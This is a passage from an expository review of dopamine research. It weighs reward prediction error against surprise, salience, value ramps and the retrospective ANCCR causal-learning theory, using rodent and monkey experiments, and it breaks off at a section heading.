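The last column gives the response relative to the variation in firing. The middle response was about twice as large as the other two, as the utility curve implied, whereas errors measured in millilitres should have produced three roughly equal responses. The second monkey's neurons showed the same pattern. In a TD model of these data, r should therefore be utility rather than volume. The dips after the smaller outcomes did not follow utility reliably across the population, perhaps because firing rates could not fall much.

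### Conditions that any error signal must meet

Most of these tests assume something about how an animal learns and what it expects. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean wanted a test that did not. They considered a person who knows the odds of a lottery and then receives a prize from it. If some brain signal is a reward prediction error, it must meet three conditions, whatever the person thinks the prizes are worth:

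- If one prize produces a larger signal than another in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery that offers both.
- If a prize produces a larger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, so must every other prize that both lotteries offer.
- All prizes that were certain to come must produce the same signal.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

| Chance of winning | Error after a win | Error after a loss |
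|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 |
| 25% | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 75% | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

For any given lottery, a win gives a larger error than a loss. Both errors fall as the chance of winning rises, and a certain win gives the same error as a certain loss. A signal that reflected only the prize would fail the last condition, because it would be larger for a certain win than for a certain loss. A signal that reflected only how unlikely the outcome was would fail the first, because it would be larger for a win than for a loss at a 25% chance of winning but smaller at 75%.

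*Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* notes that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, and that they hold even if the signal is not proportional to the error. The second point matters for dopamine neurons because their dips are much smaller than their bursts. But the test does not show whether the brain uses the signal to learn.

*Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the test to human brain imaging. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, which rules out every RPE model of that signal. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula may instead respond to how salient an outcome is. A related test, *Measuring beliefs and rewards*, found that activity in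 the nucleus accumbens met the conditions, with evidence of separate signals for positive and negative errors. Brain imaging measures changes in blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so these results show that an error-like signal exists in regions that receive dopamine, but not that dopamine produces it.

Some common measures can't be used for the test. Researchers who record brain waves often subtract the response to wins from the response to losses and study the difference. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* explains that this difference can't show whether better lotteries lower the response to every prize, because checking that requires separate measurements of the responses to wins and losses.

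### Adding and removing errors with light

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used artificial bursts to undo blocking. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how they taught rats that cue A led to food, then presented A together with a new cue X before the same food. When they used light to activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) as the food arrived, the rats later responded more to X.

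According to the comparator hypothesis, another explanation of blocking, the animal does learn about X but responds to it only weakly because A predicts food better. In some experiments, animals began responding to a blocked cue after extensive training that A no longer led to food, as the hypothesis predicts. The weak response of dopamine neurons to a blocked cue might then reflect this comparison rather than a lack of learning. But Steinberg's group tested X without stimulation, so the earlier bursts must have had a lasting effect. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* takes this as evidence that the bursts caused learning.

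Other experimenters tested negative errors with a procedure called over-expectation. Suppose a rat learns that cues A and B each predict one food pellet. If both cues appear together, the rat should expect two pellets. If it gets only one, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and the rat learns to expect less from each cue. The experimenters instead gave the expected two pellets, so there should have been no error, but briefly silenced dopamine neurons in the VTA during the reward. The rats later responded less to A and B, as if they had received less food than expected. So a brief pause in firing can weaken what an animal has learned, even though the firing rate has little room to fall.

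### The backward shift

A TD learner with short eligibility traces should show errors at intermediate moments as learning proceeds from the reward back to the cue. Schultz and colleagues simulated a trial with two cues, at time steps 10 and 20, and a reward at step 60. The positive error moved back from the reward and eventually settled at the earlier cue. The learner learned to predict the time of the reward well before the earlier cue began to produce a response. The model also predicted that, after training, omitting the later cue would cause a dip at the moment it usually appeared.

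The original monkey recordings showed the beginning and end of this process much more clearly than the middle. For years, experimenters looked for a gradual shift and did not find one, as in the rat study mentioned earlier. In 2022, Amo and colleagues detected one in mice learning to associate a cue with a delayed reward. This shift is harder to explain if dopamine neurons simply come to respond to the cue and the reward as separate events. TD learning can account for both the rat and the mouse results by assuming different eligibility traces, so finding a gradual shift supports the theory more than failing to find one would count against it.

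### A circuit that computes the difference

To produce a TD error, dopamine neurons need an input that reflects value and a mechanism that compares the input's current level with its recent level. Campbell and colleagues looked for both in the loop between the VTA and the nucleus accumbens in mice.

In the first experiment, mice received light that activated dopamine fibres in the accumbens instead of a natural reward. One odour preceded the light on 75% of trials, and another odour never did. Over training, dopamine release began to rise at the paired odour and to dip when the light failed to come. The response to the light shrank when the mice could expect it. These changes were small, and the cue response and the dip were each about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

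Accumbens neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor began to respond more strongly to the odour that predicted the light. They did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled a learned value rather than an error. Neurons with the D2 receptor did not change in this way.

The D1 stimulation described earlier tested the other half of the loop, in mice with no training. In continuous time, the TD error is

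δ(t) = r(t) + V′(t) + ln(γ)V(t)

where V′ is the rate at which value is changing and the last term reflects discounting. Campbell and colleagues found that dopamine release followed a simple filter of D1 activity, which gives positive weight to the most recent activity and negative weight to activity slightly earlier. This filter accounted for 81% of the variation in release in data they had held back for testing. A model without the subtraction did worse, and more complicated models did no better.

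Activating D1 neurons initially made dopamine neurons fire more, which is surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact. The response began within 50 milliseconds, but the experiment did not identify the intervening connections.

To test the circuit with a natural reward, Campbell and colleagues also trained mice to associate odours with water, then silenced the accumbens with a drug. Silencing it made dopamine neurons respond much more to predicted water and less to the odour that predicted it, but did not increase their response to unpredicted water. This result would be expected if the accumbens normally supplies part of the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from reward.

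### Which dopamine neurons show the pattern

Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that the pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the VTA to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. It also appears in the substantia nigra, where Waelti and colleagues recorded most of the neurons in their blocking test. Dopamine neurons elsewhere often fit the pattern poorly. Dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum, for instance, respond strongly to new or threatening stimuli and much less to the value of a reward, while other dopamine neurons fire when an animal starts to move.

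Even within one region, dopamine neurons vary in their responses to reward. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 reward-responsive dopamine neurons in normal rats. As a group, they fired more when an unexpected reward came and less when an expected reward was omitted. When tested individually, only 13 showed a significant positive prediction error and 7 a significant negative one. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, 37 neurons as a group responded more to unpredicted than to predicted water, but the difference was not significant in every neuron.

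*Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* reports that a few dopamine neurons in the rat VTA, unlike most, fire more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one arrives. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also rose after a missing reward, and the rise correlated with how actively the rats moved on to seek the next one.

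## How a value error differs from surprise

Kamin concluded that an outcome has to surprise an animal before the animal learns from it, and people often use "surprise" and "prediction error" as if they meant the same thing. But an event can be very surprising without being better or worse than expected. Information theory measures surprise by itself. If an event had probability p, then

surprise = −log₂ p

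and the unit is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit of surprise. Each further halving of the probability adds one bit, and an event that was certain carries none.

Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 on 90% of trials. Without discounting, the cue's learned value is 0.9. A nearby lamp also changes colour on 10% of trials, but this change is unrelated to the reward.

| Event | Probability | Signed error | Unsigned error | Surprise |
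|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward comes | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 bits |
| The reward fails to come | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 3.32 bits |
| The lamp changes colour | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 bits |

The missing reward and the lamp are equally surprising, but only the missing reward is worse than expected. If the reward were worth 10 instead of 1, the errors for its arrival (+0.1) and its absence (−0.9) would both be ten times as large, but the surprise would stay the same. Once the learner knows that the reward arrives on 90% of trials, the errors average to zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). Surprise is never negative, so it can't cancel, and the surprise at the reward's arrival or absence still averages 0.47 bits per trial.

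The unsigned error is the size of the value error without its direction. It is still measured in value, so it is zero for the lamp. But usage varies. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, use "unsigned prediction error" for surprise about any kind of outcome, so a report of unsigned errors may be unrelated to value.

### Surprise and the speed of learning

In 1980 the psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that an animal learns faster about a cue whose consequences it has recently failed to predict. Diederen and Fletcher express the idea as a rule for the learning rate α:

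new α = η|δ| + (1 − η) × old α

Here |δ| is the unsigned error on the last trial, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the learning rate α responds to it. The prediction still changes by αδ, where δ is the signed error.

Suppose η is 0.5 and a learner has seen a reward of 1 so reliably that its learning rate, α, has fallen to 0.1. If the reward is omitted, the prediction error, δ, is −1. The prediction drops only from 1 to 0.9, but α jumps to 0.55, so a second omission lowers the prediction to about 0.4. If the reward had instead doubled, δ would have been +1 and the prediction would have risen to 1.1, but α would still have jumped to 0.55. The sign of δ determines whether the prediction rises or falls, but only its size affects how fast the learner revises the prediction next time.

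This rule can explain latent inhibition, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule could not. When nothing follows a new cue, there is no error, so α halves at each presentation. If α starts at 0.5, five presentations reduce it to about 0.016, and the animal then learns almost nothing from the first pairing with food.

A brain signal for surprise or for unsigned error should rise when an expected reward fails to come. Most dopamine neurons fire less instead, which fits a signed value error. It is harder to explain why some neurons respond to bad events as they do to good ones, and why some responses follow events that seem to have no value.

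### Neurons excited by good and bad events

In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) recorded from 103 neurons in two monkeys and identified the cells as dopamine neurons by their firing properties. In some blocks of trials, three pictures signalled a 100, 50 or 0% chance of apple juice. In other blocks, three pictures signalled the same chances of an air puff to the face.

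The picture that guaranteed an airpuff inhibited 24 neurons, excited 38 and had no clear effect on 41. The 24 inhibited neurons behaved as a value error should. The 38 excited neurons fired more as the outcome became more likely, whether it was juice or an airpuff.

The design allows a more exact comparison than simply calling the second group surprise neurons. The three pictures in a block appeared equally often. Let an airpuff be worth −1, and suppose that before seeing a picture, the monkey expects the average value of the three, −0.5.

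| Picture | Surprise | Signed error | Unsigned error | Size of the expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% airpuff | 1.58 bits | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% airpuff | 1.58 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0% airpuff | 1.58 bits | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the values in the last column fall steadily from top to bottom, as the firing of the 38 neurons did. These neurons seem to have responded to how much the coming event mattered, which Matsumoto and Hikosaka call motivational salience. Their firing also correlated with how quickly the monkey looked at a picture, but only once the picture had come to predict juice or an airpuff.

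Responses to the outcomes themselves complicate this. An unexpected airpuff excited only 11 neurons and inhibited 47. The 11 fired less when a picture had predicted the airpuff, as a signal for surprise would, but they did not respond when an expected airpuff failed to come. After the 50% picture, an airpuff and its absence are equally surprising, at one bit each, so surprise can't explain why the neurons responded only to the airpuff. Matsumoto and Hikosaka doubt that salience explains the responses to outcomes and omissions.

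The neurons that the airpuff picture excited tended to lie in the upper, outer part of the substantia nigra, while those it inhibited tended to lie lower and nearer the midline, some in the VTA. This division does not hold neatly across species. In *Convergent Processing of Both Positive and Negative Motivational Signals*, Wang and Tsien (2011) found that about a quarter of the probable dopamine neurons they recorded in the VTA of mice fired more when the mice were dropped or shaken. Most of the others went quiet, then rebounded when the event ended.

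### A change of flavour

An airpuff has a negative value. In *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features*, Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017) tried to produce surprise with no value error by switching a reward between two flavours that rats liked equally. Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018) used the same task and describe it in detail in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*. An odour told a rat whether to go to the left well, the right well or either. One well gave one drop of flavoured milk and the other gave three, with chocolate on one side and vanilla on the other. About every 65 trials, the experimenters swapped either the numbers of drops or the flavours without warning.

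The rats' dopamine neurons responded to the changes in number as expected if they signal value errors. But the same neurons also fired more when only the flavour changed, and this extra firing faded as the rats got used to the change.

Exchanging the flavours could still produce a value error. If chocolate had previously come three drops at a time, a first drop of it on the one-drop side could lead the rat to expect two more, creating a positive error. Some rats did briefly choose the one-drop side more often after an exchange. On the three-drop side, though, the new flavour had previously come as a single drop. The same reasoning therefore predicts a negative error and a dip in firing there, but dopamine neurons fired more on that side too.

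Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, repeated the test with grape and tropical punch drinks. They recorded 30 probable dopamine neurons, which fired more after the flavour changed in either direction. The new flavour could not be identified from any single neuron, but a computer could identify it from the pattern across all 30. This worked only for drops whose flavour had just changed, and only in the early trials after the change, so the pattern was tied to flavours the rats had failed to predict. The pattern combined neurons from seven rats, with no more than nine from any one rat.

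### Errors about neutral sounds

The surprising event in the flavour experiments was still a reward, whereas the first stage of sensory preconditioning involves no reward. An animal first experiences two neutral cues in sequence, A and then B. Later, B is presented without A and comes to predict food. If the animal then looks for food when it meets A, it must have learned that A leads to B during the first stage, before either cue predicted food.

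Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release during this procedure in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats. Over two sessions, the rats heard 12 pairings of sound A with sound B and 12 of C with D, each sound lasting ten seconds, with no food. At first, all four sounds caused similar peaks in dopamine. All the peaks shrank with repetition, as expected of a response to novelty, but the peaks for B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further than for A and C.

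Two more groups of rats helped to show why.

- In five rats, the experimenters reversed the order partway through a third session, so that B came before A and D before C. The accumbens response to B and D, almost gone by then, returned at once. These sounds were no newer than before, so fading novelty can't explain the earlier decline.
- In six rats, the experimenters exchanged the second sounds, so that A led to D and C to B. Dopamine rose again at the second sound, although another sound still preceded it. The rats must have predicted a particular sound and not merely that some sound would follow.

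When food later followed B in the main group, dopamine at the same sites showed the usual value error, more clearly in the accumbens than in the dorsomedial striatum.

A pure value error could explain the smaller response to B if sounds are slightly rewarding in themselves, perhaps because a new sound might turn out to matter. If each sound is worth 0.2, a trained TD learner has an error of 0.4 at A and 0 at B. Costa and colleagues answer that the response to A should then have grown, but it shrank. However, the worth of a sound could have faded as its novelty wore off. The exchange of B and D is harder to explain this way. The experimenters varied which sound had which role from rat to rat, so B and D were worth the same on average. Replacing one with the other therefore gives a value error of zero, yet dopamine rose.

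The link between the dopamine responses and what the rats learned is weaker. In the final test, six control rats checked for food more during A than during C. This difference tended to be larger in the rats whose dopamine response to B and D had shrunk most in the first stage. But the six rats' dopamine responses to A and C in that test were about equal, although only A should have led them to expect food. An earlier study using electrodes had found more firing to A than to C.

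Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence that dopamine affects learning of this kind. Sharpe and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, showed that one neutral cue can block learning about another, as in Kamin's experiments with shock, and that activating dopamine neurons restores the learning. A faster learning rate alone cannot easily explain this, because δ is zero when a cue is fully blocked, and αδ is then zero however large α becomes. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three further experiments in which rats linked cues that preceded artificial dopamine bursts to whatever came next, whether or not it was a reward, but the cues did not gain value.

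### One general error or two components

According to Costa and colleagues, dopamine carries a general prediction error, and errors about reward are one part of it. On this view, the brain compares what it predicted with what happened along many dimensions, such as the identity of a sound, the flavour of a drink and the amount of food. Research suggests that the animal's own actions may be another dimension. Ordinary reward experiments would mostly reveal the value part of the error, because experimenters vary the amount and probability of reward.

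The alternative leaves the value error unchanged and adds a separate response to novelty or salience. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, propose several types of dopamine neuron, connected to different brain networks, for rewarding, aversive and alerting events. In another version, a single burst has two parts, a very fast one that any intense event can trigger and a later one that reflects value. The fast part does not easily explain the response to the exchanged sounds, because that response built up over one to three seconds.

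The airpuff results support a separate component, because value and salience appeared largely in different neurons. The flavour and preconditioning results support a general error, because the responses depended on exactly what the animal had predicted, and in the flavour experiments the same neurons also signalled value errors. Geoffrey Schoenbaum co-authored all the flavour studies and both named preconditioning studies, so replication by other laboratories would be especially useful.

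Costa and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with salience if salience includes unexpectedness. Under that definition the two accounts are nearly the same, and only more specific versions make different predictions. The clearest test would be to play A and omit B before B has ever predicted food. If the neurons signal a signed error about sounds, their firing should dip, as it does when a reward is missing. If they signal surprise, it should rise. If they signal salience but respond only to actual events, like the 11 airpuff neurons, it should not change. Costa and colleagues did play A alone in their final test, but by then B predicted food, so any dip could have been an ordinary value error. They also say that a general error need not produce both rises and dips. Unless they specify when it should, no result of this test could count against their account.

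Another test would vary loudness and predictability separately. If dopamine responds to physical salience, a loud sound the rat expects should produce a larger response than a quiet sound it doesn't expect. If dopamine signals errors in predicting sounds, the unexpected quiet sound should produce the larger response.

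## Whether dopamine carries an error, a value or a causal label

Some researchers doubt that dopamine carries a prediction error of any kind, even in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence is strongest. Dopamine there sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already expects, which looks more like a value than an error. Others argue that dopamine marks events whose causes the animal should learn, and that this signal merely resembles an error in the usual experiments.

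### Dopamine ramps

In 2013, Howe and colleagues measured dopamine in the ventral striatum of rats running through mazes to a familiar reward. Dopamine kept rising until the rats reached the goal, and it rose higher for larger rewards. In 2016, Hamid and colleagues found similar rises in rats working for sugar pellets. They concluded that dopamine signals how much future reward the animal currently expects, and so whether effort is worthwhile.

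These ramps look like value, which grows as a reward gets closer. They could also be temporal-difference (TD) error, which is zero at every step of a familiar route only if value rises exactly as fast as discounting requires. The table shows an animal at five positions along a route, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ at 0.9. The steeper values are the square of the fraction of the route covered.

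| Position | Correct value | Error on arrival | Steeper value | Error on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | – | 0.04 | – |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |

Dudhabhate and Costa note that a TD error can ramp if value is a sufficiently convex function of closeness to the goal, meaning that value rises more and more steeply as the goal gets closer.

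An ordinary TD learner would not keep such a curve, because it would use the errors to raise the earlier values until the errors vanished. Kato and Morita proposed in 2016 that forgetting keeps the errors from vanishing. If a fraction φ of each value fades between visits, the values settle when learning just replaces what fades, roughly when αδ = φV. The remaining error is then φV/α, which is proportional to value and so ramps as value does.

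### Jumps through a virtual corridor

In 2020, Kim, Malik and colleagues found a way to distinguish a value signal from an error signal. Mice moved through a virtual corridor toward a reward, and on some trials the experimenters suddenly moved them further along. With the steeper values in the table, a jump from position 3 to 5 gives an error of 0.54 and a jump from 2 to 5 gives 0.74, but the value after either jump is 1. A value signal should therefore step up to the same level after both jumps, while an error signal should spike, with a higher spike after the longer jump.

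Jumps produced dopamine spikes on top of the ramp, and longer jumps to the same place produced larger spikes. The effect of jumps of equal length also depended on where they ended, as expected if the value curve is not a straight line. The ramp became steeper when the corridor moved past faster, but a value signal would also climb faster, so the jumps are stronger evidence that dopamine follows changes in value.

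The dual-process model of 2026 offers a reason why errors persist in animals that already know the task. It gives the brain two estimates of value. One is a cached value, which TD learning builds up slowly. The other is an inferred value, which the animal works out from its knowledge of the layout and of the reward at the goal. The error is

δ = r + γV_mix(s′) − V_cached(s)

where V_mix combines the two estimates. The error exists to correct the cached value, so only the cached value belongs in the prediction. The target should use the best information available, including the inferred value.

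If the inferred values are already correct, the cached values are still 0, and V_mix is the average of the two, the error ramps from 0.33 on arrival at position 2 to 0.45 at position 5. The ramp disappears as the cached values catch up. In simulations, this arrangement learned faster than ordinary TD learning. Putting the inferred values on both sides of the subtraction made learning slower than leaving them out.

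The model fits two findings that earlier explanations of ramps did not. In rats running a maze, a single reward at a goal raised the ramp on the next visit, even when the rat came by another route. In mice running back and forth along a track, ramps faded over long training and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards at the two ends. The model also predicts that silencing the frontal cortex's input to dopamine neurons will abolish ramps. An experiment that did this would test the model more directly than fitting existing data does.

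### Ramps and the time between trials

A further result is hard to explain by either forgetting or inferred values. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar water one second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed pitch steadily, and the changing pitch indicated how close the reward was. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

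Dopamine ramped only when the pitch changed and the gaps between trials were short. Ramps appeared on the first day after a switch from long gaps to short ones. A second group of nine mice, trained in a different order, showed the same result. Within the short-gap sessions, ramps tended to be weaker after longer gaps. In a virtual corridor, ramps again appeared only with short gaps, though they took longer to develop.

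A pure value signal should have risen in both conditions, because the changing pitch indicated the approaching reward equally well. If values fade with time, longer gaps between trials should produce larger ramps, but they abolished them. The dual-process model treats reaching the goal as the end of an episode, so its calculations exclude the wait for the next trial. Floeder and colleagues had predicted the result from a different theory, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward.

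### How retrospective learning works

A TD learner looks forward from a cue and asks what follows it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead look back from a reward and ask what came before it. Rewards are much rarer than sights and sounds, so this requires fewer comparisons. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It works as follows:

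1. Every cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time.
2. When a reward arrives, the animal checks the strength of each cue's trace and compares it with that trace's average strength at all times. If a tone's trace averages 0.9 at rewards and 0.2 overall, the difference of 0.7 means that the tone precedes reward more than chance would explain.
3. The animal converts this backward association into a forward prediction.
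4. It combines the backward and forward associations into a net contingency. If this passes a threshold, the animal concludes that the cue causes the reward, and then learns the delay between them.
5. For each event, the animal subtracts whatever its known causes already explain. The result is the adjusted net contingency, which dopamine is supposed to signal.

The conversion in step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

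P(reward follows cue) = P(cue preceded reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The backward and forward associations can differ greatly, as two cases show.

| | Rewards preceded by the cue | Rewards per cue | Cues followed by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cues and 10 rewards, each after a cue | 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 cues and 200 rewards, half of them after a cue | 50% | 2 | 100% |

In this theory, a burst of dopamine means that the present event matters and that the animal should learn what caused it. Unexpected juice therefore produces a burst. Once the animal has learned that a light causes the juice, the response to the juice shrinks. The light now matters too, so it produces its own burst, which helps the animal learn what comes before the light. If the juice doesn't come, the signal is negative.

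This is the classic pattern of a reward prediction error. In simulations, ANCCR also reproduced blocking, over-expectation and the effects of reward probability, so most of the standard evidence cannot distinguish it from TD learning.

ANCCR explains the effect of gaps on ramps through the memory traces in step 1. When events come often, traces should fade quickly so that the animal does not link a reward to something irrelevant that happened long before it. Only the last part of the changing tone then gets much credit for the reward, and the dopamine response grows as the pitch approaches its final value. When events are rare, traces last longer, so the start of the tone gets the credit. Floeder and colleagues found a larger response to the start of the tone when the gaps were long.

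### Experiments that separate the theories

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which they expected the two theories to make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one test, eight mice new to such experiments received drops of sugar water at random moments. A TD error should be largest at first, when nothing predicts the drops. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the response didn't grow because the drops became more valuable to them.

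In another test, experimenters taught mice that sugar water came three seconds after a tone began, then lengthened the delay to nine seconds. With γ at 0.9 per second, the tone's value should fall by almost half. The mice soon learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. ANCCR predicts little change because nine seconds is still short compared with the half-minute between trials.

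Jeong and colleagues also trained mice with two cues in sequence and suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. According to their TD simulations, the first cue should then have gained no positive dopamine response, because the error at the second cue trains the response to the first. Every mouse still learned, and dopamine responses to the first cue developed.

Other tests depended more on the choice of TD model. In one, a brief tone always preceded sugar water by three seconds, but tones came at random, so a second tone sometimes sounded before the first reward had arrived. In a TD model whose clock restarts at every tone, the second tone would delay the predicted reward and produce a negative error. Dopamine rose, though by less than usual. But a TD model that tracked both coming rewards would not predict a delay. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot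 rule out every possible choice of states.

In their tests, Jeong and colleagues saw no gradual backward shift of the dopamine response, although Amo and colleagues, at another laboratory, had found one.

### Learning from fewer trials

A simple TD learner corrects a fixed fraction of the error on each trial, so more trials in the same time should produce more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* by giving thirsty mice a quarter-second tone, then sugar water one second after the tone ended. The groups differed only in the time between trials. The researchers judged that a mouse had learned when its licking at the tone showed a lasting increase.

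| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 s | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were spaced 30 to 600 seconds apart, the total time mice took to learn was almost constant, so mice that had a tenth as many trials learned ten times as much from each. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, emerging after 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

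Mice with long gaps also had fewer trials per day, heard fewer sounds and spent more time in the apparatus without reward, any of which could have explained their faster learning. Burke and colleagues tested these explanations separately. Mice with 60-second gaps still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, even when they then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Mice with 600-second gaps still learned quickly when other tones sounded about once a minute.

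The most informative test omitted half the rewards. With 60 seconds between trials, this doubled the time between rewards but not the time between tones. The mice then learned after about 45 rewards, half as many as when a reward followed every tone, and the total number of tones they needed hardly changed. So the time between rewards, not between tones, determined how much the mice learned from each reward.

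This result also counts against theories in which learning depends on how much information a cue provides about the timing of reward. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* defends such a theory, and describes sharp changes in dopamine at the start and end of a tone that suspended rewards. Burke and colleagues point out that in these theories, learning depends on how the time spent waiting between trials compares with the time spent within them. Leaving out half the rewards doubles both times per reward, so the number of rewards needed to learn should not change.

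ANCCR predicts the rule because it updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, but updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. Bayes' rule combines these quantities correctly only if they cover the same stretch of the past. An estimate with learning rate α reflects roughly the last 1/α updates, which cover T/α seconds if rewards come every T seconds. To keep this span constant, α must be proportional to T, so each reward must count ten times as much when rewards are ten times rarer.

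TD learning can produce some benefit from spacing. Long gaps without reward lower the value of the state before the cue, which makes the error at the cue larger. But even the best-fitting version that Burke and colleagues tried needed more total time when trials were further apart. They also tried a TD model whose learning rate rose with the time between rewards, as in ANCCR. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, this model scored 353, compared with 446 for ordinary TD learning and 347 for ANCCR.

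The amended model came close to matching the animals' behaviour, but it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response to the cue. Its main weakness is that TD learning does not explain why the learning rate should depend on the time between rewards. This dependence also seems partly specific to the type of reward. When mice received free chocolate milk between trials, they needed 12 trials to learn about the sugar water. The rule predicts 26.8 trials if all rewards count and 8.5 if only sugar water counts.

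Replay is another possible amendment. If the brain replays past trials during the gaps, longer gaps would provide more practice. The extra tones should then have competed for replay and slowed learning, but learning was not slower. This result could still fit if the brain mainly replays rewarded trials, though that account would have much in common with retrospective learning.

### Why omission dips come late

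In the mice that received only half the rewards, Burke and colleagues found that the cue response emerged after an average of 25 trials without reward, whereas the omission dip emerged after 107.

Gradual TD learning predicts the opposite order, with the dip at an omitted reward appearing before the response to the cue. In the earlier two-state example, the waiting state gained value one trial before the cue did. If the experimenter had omitted the reward on the second trial, the learner would have had an error of −0.5 at the usual reward time and no error at the cue. Long eligibility traces would let the cue gain value as early as the waiting state, but they would not make the dip appear later in training.

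The cue response reached half its final size after 41 omission trials, and the dip after 176. Dips are harder to detect because they are small, but this alone does not explain the delay. If each dip were proportional to the error, it would reach half its final size when the error did. A dip that appeared only once the error passed some minimum size would come later, but Burke and colleagues did not test such a model.

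In a more promising version of TD learning, the animal would learn that the cue leads to reward before learning when the reward will come. Until it knew the timing, it could not register a missing reward at any definite moment. Burke and colleagues accept that such a model might fit their data, but note that it would conflict with a gradual backward shift of the error through the trial. In ANCCR, the delay follows from the order of learning, because a missing reward becomes an event only after the animal has concluded that the cue causes the reward.

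### Extra rewards with and without a cue

The best evidence against ANCCR comes from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B led to none. Odour A began 40% of trials, and another 40% had no odour and no water. They then gave water on 75% of these blank trials. For one group the extra water came without warning, and for another a new odour, C, preceded it.

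Giving free rewards in this way is called contingency degradation, because it makes the original cue less informative. After the change, both groups received water on 75% of trials with A and 50% of trials without it. In both groups, A preceded half of all rewards. A theory based only on these proportions should therefore predict the same result for both groups.

When the extra water came without a cue, the mice licked less at odour A and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. When odour C preceded the extra water, licking at A did not fall, and the dopamine response fell much less. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's parameters, and none reproduced this pattern.

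TD learning can explain the difference if the learner also assigns value to the time between trials. Unannounced water could arrive at any moment, which raises the value of that time and shrinks the error at odour A. When odour C comes before the extra water, the water is always at least a few seconds away between trials, so discounting makes that time less valuable and the error at odour A shrinks less.

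Qian and colleagues needed more than one waiting state to get a good quantitative fit. Their best model had an early state, in which no trial was about to start, and a late state, in which one was. The learner could not observe the change between them, so it weighted the value of each state by its probability. The mice's licking supported this model. When unannounced water was possible, odour B made the mice stop licking, because it meant that no water would come for at least ten seconds. They then gradually started again.

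Qian and colleagues had designed these states by hand for this task. To test whether a learner could discover them, they used TD errors to train small artificial neural networks to predict value, giving them information only about odours and water. The networks reproduced the dopamine results and developed internal states similar to the hand-designed ones. This partly answers the complaint that TD theorists can always find states to fit the data.

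TD learning explains the licking less well than it explains the dopamine response. Odour A led to water just as often after the change, so its value while the mouse waited for the water stayed the same, yet the mice licked less. According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, licking in such experiments follows the average dopamine response rather than value. Dopamine might therefore affect licking directly as well as train values, but TD learning doesn't include that direct effect.

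### The reply from generalization

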